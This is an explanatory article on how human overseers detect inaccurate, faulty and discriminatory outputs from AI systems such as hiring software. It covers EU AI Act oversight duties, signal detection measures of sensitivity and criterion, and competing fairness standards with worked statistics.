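# How human overseers detect inaccurate, faulty and discriminatory AI outputs

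## What an overseer is asked to detect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people, called overseers, watch an AI system while it is in use and act when something goes wrong. Some overseers do nothing else, but many are ordinary users of the system, such as a radiologist who reads scans alongside an AI tool, an air traffic controller with software that predicts collisions, or a recruiter with a ranked list of applicants. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including software for recruitment, education and migration control. The hope behind such rules is that people will catch the risks that remain after technical safeguards. To do that, they must first notice that something is wrong.

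### What can go wrong in front of one recruiter

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hypothetical employer that screens applicants by asking them to film themselves answering interview questions. One software module transcribes the answers, and a second, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person from 0 to 100 percent fit. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite in, but may ignore them. The software has an ordinary weakness. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more common when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score.

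An inaccurate output is one that is wrong when compared with the facts or with a correct answer, such as a score of 41 percent for an applicant who answers well but has a bad microphone. The manager could discover this error by playing the video. The person's performance in the job would be a firmer check, but it is available only later and only for people the firm hires.

A system malfunctions when it does not operate as intended, but this need not make any single output look wrong. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on recruitment software that contains another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that scores may become inconsistent if the supplier updates its model or has an outage. Applicants from the first week of a hiring round could then be scored on a different scale from the second-week applicants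 they compete with. Every score might still look plausible, and the sign of trouble would be an unexpected shift in the overall rankings.

In physical systems, a malfunction can be an unsafe state. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic software that resolves one conflict between flight paths but creates another by doing so. It is less clear what a safe state would be for a hiring system. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* on a 2025 research seminar where a working group on recruitment listed that question among the open challenges.

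A discriminatory output, or pattern of outputs, treats people worse because of a protected attribute, or disadvantages a protected group without justification. Protected attributes are those on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. First language is often linked to ethnic origin, so the transcription fault may be discriminatory. Suppose it lowers each non-native speaker's score by five points. A manager who opens one file at a time will probably never notice that a 62 should have been a 67, but the difference shows up when someone compares groups. For this reason, the seminar's recruitment group separated risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination.

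AI systems can infringe other rights, for instance through degrading treatment or a breach of privacy. In hiring, one such right is the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Punzi and colleagues point out that the employer must be able to give an applicant clear and meaningful details of the main elements of the decision. A score may be accurate and even-handed even though nobody at the firm can explain it, and the manager will not find that problem by checking the score against the video.

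These failures overlap, and fixing one can leave another in place. A manager who listens to a recording and corrects its score has fixed one inaccurate output, but the fault in the transcription and the disadvantage to other non-native speakers remain.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means noticing and interpreting signs of a problem. Gaube and colleagues describe it as continuously checking a system's behaviour and outputs against performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Intervention means responding to a problem by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the system.

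Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an effective overseer needs "epistemic access", which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and a way to reduce it, and "causal power", the ability to make a real difference, along with self-control and fitting intentions. Knowledge and power can't replace each other, since an overseer can't prevent harm if the stop button doesn't work or if they don't know when to press it.

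The distinction also matters when measuring detection. A hiring manager may notice that a transcript is garbled but keep the score because the post must be filled by Friday. The manager has detected the fault, but it won't appear in a log of overrides. Another manager may distrust the software and overrule every third score regardless of its quality. Some of those scores will be flawed, so anyone who treats overrides as detections will count faults the manager never noticed.

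Having a formal role in the process does not amount to monitoring either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, contrasts two European rules on this point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and an organisation might try to satisfy it by adding a person who approves each output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The paper concludes that having to click "approve" for every decision does not make someone an overseer if they do it without real judgment.

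Sterz and colleagues treat watching a system's overall performance as an extra duty that an overseer may have, separate from oversight itself, whereas Gaube and colleagues count it as part of oversight. The wider definition is more useful here because drift (a change in the system's accuracy over time) and disparities between groups show up mainly in overall performance.

### Three levels of monitoring

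Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases, often over days or weeks, and leads to changes in the system or in the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations; the example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order that developers retrain a model. The levels are roles, and one person may hold several. In the hiring case they look like this:

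| Level | Overseer | What the overseer watches | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription error rate and audio quality for each applicant; accents and dialects that may upset the transcription | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks over time, fairness metrics, shifts in scores for subgroups of applicants | Warn the other two overseers; stop the scoring module |
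| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report, to judge whether they are fairness issues | Warn the other two overseers; stop the scoring module; propose remedies |

The arrangement puts someone in a position to see each kind of failure, but it has gaps, some of which Gaube and colleagues identify. The hiring manager must judge whether each applicant's score is fit to use, with many applicants and little time, and so may miss unsuitable scores. When the group wrote out the roles and decision thresholds for this case, they also found a risk that responsibility would become blurred between two people who both formally held it. The compliance officer works from reports, and so has nothing to assess if the manager misses a disadvantage and the dashboard has no metric for it.

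The framework is conceptual and grew out of the 2025 seminar. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it helped them think through who should watch what. They did not test whether overseers working within such a structure catch more faults than others.

### What has to be in place before anyone can notice

For monitoring to succeed at any level, Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions: the relevant signs must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. (How well the person tells flawed outputs from sound ones, and how much evidence they demand, are separate quantities.)

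Signs of a failure may not be available to the overseer. The hiring manager can see a transcription error rate only because someone built a tool that calculates it. Signs may also come late, be scattered across several systems, or arise far from where the failure finally appears. In the recruitment software that Punzi and colleagues describe, the system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores the match and draws up a shortlist for the recruiter to review. An applicant whom the system wrongly scored low may not be on the shortlist, and then even an attentive recruiter has no occasion to notice the error.

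Commercial secrecy further limits what an overseer can see. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model need only give high-level documentation to companies that build on it, while the detailed account of design and training goes to the authorities. Punzi and colleagues argue that the software company therefore struggles to document how its own product reaches a score, and that the employer who uses the product may then struggle to oversee it.

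Overseers can miss a sign that is on the screen. This may happen because the interface is cluttered, they have too little time, their training is weak or their motivation is low. Clear alerts and training that directs attention to the cues that matter help them manage the load.

Interpreting a cue is the last difficulty and perhaps the least visible. Suppose the warning tool reports that the software misheard one word in six. Those errors may have affected only filler words, or they may have garbled the applicant's best answer. An overseer's prior beliefs, experience and the expected consequences of a mistake affect how they interpret the cue. A manager who already thinks a strong accent means poor communication could take the low score as confirmation and not investigate further.

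When an overseer misses a problem, an outside observer can't tell from the miss alone which precondition failed, but the remedy depends on which one it was. Better training won't help an overseer who never receives the relevant data, and another dashboard won't help one who misreads the dashboard they already have.

### The legal task under the AI Act

The AI Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

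Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Points (a) to (c) concern monitoring:

- Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and to monitor its operation, including so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".
- Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.
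- Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods exist.

Points (d) and (e) concern the power to intervene, by disregarding, overriding or reversing an output (d) or by halting the system in a safe state (e).

Paragraph 4 does not mention discrimination, which is covered through the reference to fundamental rights in paragraph 2. The omission matters in practice because discrimination need not be an anomaly. If software has marked down non-native speakers since its first day, an overseer who looks for departures from its normal performance will find none. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act also gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. An overseer therefore has to take that standard from another source.

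The tendency in point (b), to rely too much on the output of an automated system, is called automation bias. Psychologists documented it long before current AI, notably in aviation. Sterz and colleagues cite an older description of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". In other words, the person takes the machine's answer as a shortcut and stops looking for evidence. Not every failure to catch a mistake is therefore automation bias. A manager who plays the whole video, weighs the answers and still wrongly agrees with the score has missed an inaccurate output, but not obviously because of automation bias.

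Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias to appear explicitly in any EU legal norm. They find it odd that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, since the bias arises among the deployer's staff, where motivation and the organisation of work contribute to it alongside the software's design. The duty also covers only awareness, and an overseer who knows of the bias may still give in to it. It would also be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. For many oversight decisions, nobody can establish that.

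Article 14(5) of the Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception could remove the second check in settings where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

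The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months, which may be a short time to detect a slow-moving pattern at an employer that hires a few people a year.

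Comparing outcomes between groups can require data that an employer does not hold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) partly addresses this by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article allows deployers of high-risk systems, exceptionally, to process special categories of personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article permits these checks but does not require them.

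Under Articles 14 and 26, the provider must make detection possible and the deployer must appoint capable people, but neither article sets a minimum share of flawed outputs that overseers must catch or a maximum share of sound ones they may wrongly flag. If an overseer misses half of the bad scores, that alone does not put anyone in breach. Langer and colleagues report that the legal working group at the 2025 seminar thought legal criteria alone could not settle the matter and that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. Technical standards and official guidelines may add more detail. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, but the Commission announced further guidelines on how to comply.

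The 2026 amendment postponed the application of Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. According to the law firm Cooley, they were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 to those built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems, which include recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using interview software it bought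 in 2025 without following these oversight rules, as long as the design does not change significantly.

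## Theory: telling flawed outputs from sound ones

An overseer who misses half of the flawed outputs may be unable to tell them from sound ones, or may see the difference but want stronger evidence before flagging anything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these two causes with signal detection theory. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in the early 1950s to study how people decide when the evidence is uncertain, for example whether they have just heard a faint tone. The conceptual paper argues that reliable detection of errors, which it defines as both inaccurate and unfair outputs, is crucial to effective oversight, and uses the theory to work out what might make people better or worse at it.

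### Four outcomes

Suppose an employer's interview software scores 1,000 applicants and a hiring manager looks over every score. Twenty of the scores are flawed, so the base rate is 2 percent. The manager either flags a score or lets it stand, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Manager flags the score | Manager lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed score (20) | Hit | Miss |
| Sound score (980) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

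The hit rate is the share of flawed scores that the manager flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound scores flagged. Both are needed to judge how well the manager tells flawed scores from sound ones. A manager who flags all 1,000 scores has a hit rate of 100%, but the false-alarm rate is also 100%, which shows that the manager isn't distinguishing between them.

### Overlapping evidence

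Each file leaves the manager with some impression that the score may be wrong, perhaps because the transcript contains a nonsensical sentence or a good answer has a low mark. The theory places these impressions on a single scale from weak to strong. Flawed scores give stronger impressions on average, but a transcription error can produce a sentence that reads well, and a sound score can look odd because the applicant rambled. The impressions from sound and flawed scores therefore form two overlapping curves when plotted on the scale. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide.

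Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the manager can only guess. At d' = 1.5 they still overlap a good deal.

Because of the overlap, the manager has to choose how strong an impression must be to justify a flag. This cut-off is the criterion, c. It is zero halfway between the peaks, positive if the manager requires stronger evidence, and negative if the manager flags on weaker evidence.

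Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to estimate both quantities. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. 50 percent corresponds to 0, 77 percent to about 0.75 and 23 percent to about −0.75. A manager who flags 77 percent of the flawed scores and 23 percent of the sound ones therefore has a d' of 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5 and a c of 0. A colleague who flags 40 percent of the flawed scores and 4 percent of the sound ones has z values of about −0.25 and −1.75, which give the same d' of 1.5 but a c of 1. The colleague tells flawed scores from sound ones equally well, but catches fewer flaws because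 of a stricter threshold for flagging.

The formulas don't work for rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent, because those rates have no finite z value. If a manager catches all 20 flaws, analysts usually make a small correction, such as counting 19.5 hits instead of 20.

### What the same overseer catches at two criteria

Applied to the 1,000 scores, these rates give the following results for d' = 1.5:

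| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed scores caught, of 20 | about 15 | about 8 |
| False alarms, of 980 | about 222 | about 39 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 6.5% | about 17% |

At c = 0 the manager catches three quarters of the flaws, but more than nine in ten flags are wrong. If the manager spends ten minutes replaying a video for each flag, the checks take about 40 hours. At c = 1 they take about 8 hours, but 12 applicants keep a flawed score.

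Moving the criterion reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. To reduce both, the manager has to become more sensitive. With a d' of 2.5 and a c of 0.5, the manager would catch 15 flaws, as in the left-hand column, but raise only 39 false alarms, as in the right-hand column.

### How the base rate changes the value of a flag

The low share of correct flags is mostly a result of how rare the flaws are. Sound scores outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are flaws to find. If the manager keeps d' at 1.5 and c at 0 while the base rate varies, the value of a flag changes enormously:

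| Flawed outputs per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 77% |
| 200 | about 46% |
| 20 | about 6.5% |
| 2 | about 0.7% |

This matters for interpreting experiments, which often include many flawed outputs so that researchers have enough of them to analyse. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the AI was wrong 30 percent of the time. An overseer whose flags are usually right in a laboratory could be equally skilled at work, where flaws are rarer, and still be wrong with most flags. If the software company improves the AI and removes nine tenths of the flaws, each remaining flag is also less likely to be right, and the manager may reasonably start to wonder whether checking is worth the trouble. The table assumes that the overseer's skill stays the same, but people may also pay less attention when flaws are rare, which experiments would need to test.

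### Choosing the best criterion

Which criterion is best depends on the base rate and on what the mistakes cost. A manager should flag a score when the expected cost of letting it stand is higher than the expected cost of flagging it. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

best c = ln[(sound outputs ÷ flawed outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets says how many times more typical of a flawed output than of a sound one the evidence must be before a flag pays. Dividing its logarithm by d' turns that requirement into a position on the scale. For the manager with d' = 1.5 and 20 flaws in 1,000 scores, it works out like this:

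| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Flaws caught, of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 8 | 39 |
| 49 | 0 | 15 | 222 |
| 100 | −0.5 | 18 | 384 |

Which of the two criteria in the example is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Moving from c = 1 to c = 0 catches about 7 more flaws but causes 183 more false alarms, or roughly 25 for each extra flaw caught. The change is worth making if wrongly scoring an applicant is more than 25 times as bad as wasting one check.

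Under the formula, an overseer with poor sensitivity should sometimes flag almost nothing. Suppose a miss is as bad as 11 false alarms, but a bad display has reduced the manager's d' to 0.5. The best criterion rises to about 3, so the manager should approve nearly every output. Approving everything can be the least harmful response to a task that gives the overseer very little to go on, though it looks like negligence and sometimes is. Telling such a manager to flag more would mainly add false alarms.

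The theory does not specify whose interests to count. A false alarm takes up the manager's time, whereas a miss harms the applicant, who may lose out on a job. A manager who considers only their own interests will therefore set a higher criterion than applicants would want. Since the AI Act sets no limit on either mistake, the employer has to decide whose interests to count, or leave that decision to each manager.

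### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so when flaws are rare, a manager can achieve high accuracy by flagging almost nothing. The manager is right about 77 percent of the time at c = 0 and about 95 percent at c = 1. A manager who never flags anything is right 98 percent of the time but misses all 20 flaws. Accuracy is highest at c = 2.6, the criterion in the top row of the table above, where a manager with d' = 1.5 flags about one score in 1,000.

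Counting flags is no better as a measure of how well someone detects flaws. A manager at c = 0 flags about 237 scores and catches about 15 flaws, while someone who flagged 237 scores at random would catch about 5.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a case in which accuracy fell although detection did not get worse. Their overseers were five language models, which audited restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's conditions, and a review showing this was always among the evidence. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. When the evidence carried no labels saying which restaurant it was about, moving from no account to a detailed one had these effects, averaged over the five models:

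| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Hit rate | 99% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 39% | 60% |
| d' | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.59 |

The overseers caught the planted errors as well as before but were more likely to judge correct work faulty, especially the three open-weight models (those whose developers publish the model files). Measured by accuracy alone, this change looks like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues tested no people on this task, so the experiment provides evidence about measurement but doesn't show how a hiring manager would react to a detailed explanation.

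With equal numbers of sound and flawed recommendations, the detailed account is worth providing only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the rates of missed errors and false alarms stayed the same but only 20 in 1,000 recommendations were flawed, a missed error would have to be about 735 times as harmful, because there would be 49 sound recommendations for every flawed one.

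### What should move sensitivity and the criterion

Langer and colleagues expect characteristics of the task, the system and the person to affect both quantities. Other researchers describe influences that fit this scheme. Gaube and colleagues discuss what helps or hinders monitoring in general, while Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, review what earlier research found about judgments of discrimination. Sorted by the quantity that each influence should mainly affect, they look like this:

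| | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Strength of the signs of a flaw; time available; long periods of passive watching | How common flaws seem to be; costs of misses and false alarms; targets that reward quick acceptance |
| System | How clearly the display presents relevant cues | Whether the system makes a recommendation |
| Person | Knowledge, training and attention | Prior beliefs, including beliefs about who is likely to suffer discrimination |

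The same factor can affect both sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c). A target of 200 files a day makes every false alarm a bigger problem for the manager, which should raise c, but it also leaves less time to look, which should lower d'. Automation bias could also affect either one. A manager who stops looking for evidence once the score appears loses sensitivity because there is less to judge by. A manager who still reads the transcript and notices the garbled answer, but assumes the software had a valid basis for the score, has raised the criterion. Making people look at the evidence should help the first manager but might do little for the second.

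Some of these expectations have experimental support. Benk and Miller gave 290 British adults sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked alone, three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and one group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Their criterion (c) was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone, and the design had no significant overall effect on sensitivity (d') or accuracy. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ.

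That is good evidence that an interface can move the criterion without visibly changing performance. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because a "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI mistake, so the lower criterion doesn't mean that people flagged more or fewer flawed outputs. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about a word puzzle, so this may not hold for, say, radiologists.

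*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments closer to the overseer's task, in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One varied what participants learned beforehand, and the other varied how the display presented the information. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, which is consistent with the idea that system design matters.

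Jakob and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier research on discrimination had used signal detection theory only as a conceptual framework, without measuring sensitivity or the criterion. They ran five studies, most of them about pay rises at a company. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a rise, then flagged decisions they suspected were biased. Each employee's portrait and name indicated their gender. People flagged more decisions when the outcome was harmful, such as a denied rise, and when the decision matched their expectations about gender discrimination. Expectations affected flagging by shifting the criterion. Harm also had a large effect on the criterion, but only a small one on sensitivity.

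If overseers of AI behave in the same way, they will be quicker to flag a low score for a woman than an undeserved high score for a man, even when the evidence is equally strong. But the decisions in these studies came from a fictional panel of human supervisors. None of these three papers measured how well people detect unfair AI outputs, so the task, system and person factors that Langer and colleagues give as examples are still predictions for that case. It is also only a prediction that overseers at work would adjust their criterion sensibly if an employer told them the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error.

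### Where the model fits badly

To calculate a hit rate, someone has to know which outputs were flawed. Experimenters can arrange this in advance. Chen and colleagues built each wrong recommendation to break exactly one condition, and Jakob and colleagues taught participants the rule that defined a deserved pay rise. An employer usually has no list of flawed outputs. It can examine the scores a manager flagged, but it won't notice misses among the hundreds of scores the manager let stand unless it rechecks a sample or plants known errors. Unfair outputs are even harder to identify because people must first choose a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier repeat an example from Langer and colleagues in which software selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men. Whether flagging this counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on the standard chosen.

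A low criterion, c, can also have different causes. Someone who demands little evidence and someone to whom everything looks suspicious will both flag a lot, and the formula gives both a low c. In their last study, Jakob and colleagues traced the effect of harm to how people decided what a fair outcome would have been, and the effect of expectations to how readily they attributed an unfair outcome to discrimination. These effects would call for different training, although both appear as a change in c.

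The theory also assumes, for convenience, that the curves for sound and flawed outputs are normal and equally wide. Real flaws range from the obvious, such as an empty transcript, to misheard words that may leave no trace. A single d' averages over both kinds, so a manager with a respectable average may still be unable to detect the subtle ones. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking for confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms change across many possible criteria.

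The basic model also assumes that each yes-or-no judgment is unaffected by the previous one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) casts doubt on this for people supervising AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and resolving a defect takes more than noticing it, but the results suggest that scrutiny can rise after a failure and fade within a task or two. If so, no single pair of d' and c values describes the whole session.

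Malfunctions are the hardest case, because overseers may have to detect a change over time. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90 percent to zero. In the last ten recordings, where every recommendation was wrong, participants still classified 58 percent correctly, so they rejected more than half of the flawed outputs. Yet afterwards only 6 of the 48 reported, unprompted, that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. A hit rate for single outputs would have given almost no indication that most participants did not report the decline.

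The theory can describe such cases if each judgment covers a batch of outputs. The transcription fault described earlier lowers non-native speakers' scores by five points. Suppose their scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. Someone who judges one file by its score alone has a d' of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2, which is close to guessing. The average of 100 such scores has a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so a technician who watches the average has a d' of 2, provided they know what it would be without the fault. If they have to compare it with the average of 100 native speakers, which is itself uncertain, d' falls to about 1.4, and the comparison only works if the two groups would otherwise have scored the same.

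## Theory: deciding what counts as a discriminatory output

An overseer who suspects that a transcript is inaccurate can check it against the recording. To call an output discriminatory, they must first choose a standard of fair treatment, and then they usually need to look at many other cases. For example, a technician who compares group averages can find that non-native speakers score lower than native speakers, but can't tell from this comparison whether the scores should be equal.

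Jakob and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier psychological research under which calling something discrimination involves judging both that someone was treated unjustly and that the cause was their membership of a group. Both judgments are hard to make from one case. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how the same official treats everyone else. A landlord who turns down a Muslim applicant may object to their religion, or may have found a tenant with sounder finances. The hiring manager, who has only one low score and one video, faces the same difficulty.

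The law also covers rules that disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the example of Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a 1971 US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a diploma for promotion. By the guide's figures, the selection rate was 6 percent for Black employees and 58 percent for white employees. The court held the requirement illegal because it had little to do with job performance. Such a gap, called disparate impact in US law, is not illegal in itself, so an overseer who finds one still has to ask whether something justifies it.

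### Four standards of fairness

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets out several that matter for recruitment. Applied to the interview software and to women and men, four common ones look like this:

| Standard | What the software must do | What an overseer needs in order to check |
|---|---|---|
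| Statistical parity | Select the same share of women as of men | Every decision and each applicant's sex |
| Impact ratio | Keep the lower selection rate, divided by the higher one, above a chosen threshold | Every decision and each applicant's sex |
| Equal error rates | Wrongly reject the same share of suitable women as of suitable men, and wrongly select the same share of unsuitable ones | Every decision, each applicant's sex, and who was really suitable |
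| Counterfactual fairness | Reach the same decision about an applicant as it would if their sex were different | A way to work out what the software would have decided |

An impact ratio of 1 means exact parity, so a threshold below 1 allows some inequality. Employers have difficulty measuring error rates because they never find out which rejected applicants would have done well.

### Why the standards conflict

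Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 of the women and 40 of the men are suitable. Researchers call these shares the groups' base rates, a different quantity from the base rate of flawed outputs. Perfect software would select exactly those 30 women and 40 men. Its error rates would be equal for both groups, at zero, but it would violate statistical parity, with an impact ratio of 0.75. Selecting 35 of each with as few mistakes as possible would mean accepting five unsuitable women and rejecting five suitable men. One in eight suitable men would then be rejected, compared with none of the suitable women.

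The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For either group,

selection rate = s × h + (1 − s) × f

where s is the share of applicants who are suitable, h is the share of suitable applicants whom the software selects, and f is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects. If h and f are the same for women and men, the gap between their selection rates is the gap in s multiplied by (h − f). When s differs, the gap disappears only if h = f, which means that the software is as likely to pick an unsuitable applicant as a suitable one.

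Another standard requires selected women and selected men to be equally likely to be suitable. Suppose h is 80 percent and f is 20 percent for everyone. The software then selects 38 women, of whom 24 are suitable (63 percent), and 44 men, of whom 32 are suitable (73 percent). As long as s differs between women and men, the software can meet this standard and have equal error rates only if it never selects an unsuitable applicant. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that earlier research found some definitions of fairness to be incompatible.

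All this assumes that the counts of suitable people are accurate. If the employer judges suitability by performance ratings from managers who underrate women, the difference between 30 and 40 may itself result from discrimination, and software with equal error rates would reproduce it. Tong and colleagues describe a similar dispute in the United States about rearrest figures, in which a gap between Black and white defendants may partly reflect how the police work.

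People's standards of fairness also depend on what they know. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data science networks, to rate the fairness of hypothetical systems for predicting cancer in two racial groups. When participants had no information about how well a separate model worked for each group, or learned that the two models did equally well, they preferred a system with equal accuracy. When they saw that the separate models differed in accuracy, they tended to rate a system that kept the difference as fairer. Participants rated summaries and did not look for flawed outputs, but the result suggests that two overseers given different background documents could disagree about the same output.

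### Three women and four men

The usual threshold for the impact ratio is 0.8. It comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Langer and colleagues apply it to example software that selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men. The impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the threshold.

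With ten applicants of each sex, these rates mean three women and four men. The rule would flag any shortlist of seven from this pool, even one drawn at random, because the most even split possible is four to three, which still fails. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 1, so the shortlist provides no evidence that the software treats women and men differently.

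*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule is not an appropriate statistical test and that US law favours significance tests over it. According to *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment*, the guidelines that set out the rule recommend using statistical measures alongside it.

How many applicants would be enough? Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for this. By convention, a test should have a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of the expected size if it exists (the power). For two groups of equal size with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

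applicants per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. For 0.30 and 0.40 the answer is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 354. A common textbook version, which pools the two rates when it sets the bar for significance, gives 356. The same version gives these results for other selection rates:

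| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 0.50 | about 82 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.75 | about 356 |
| 36% and 40% | 0.90 | about 2,310 |
| 3% and 4% | 0.75 | about 5,300 |

An employer that selects very few people needs about fifteen times as much data to confirm the same impact ratio of 0.75. Selection rates of 36 and 40 percent would pass the four-fifths rule, but over thousands of applicants the gap could still deprive many women of an interview.

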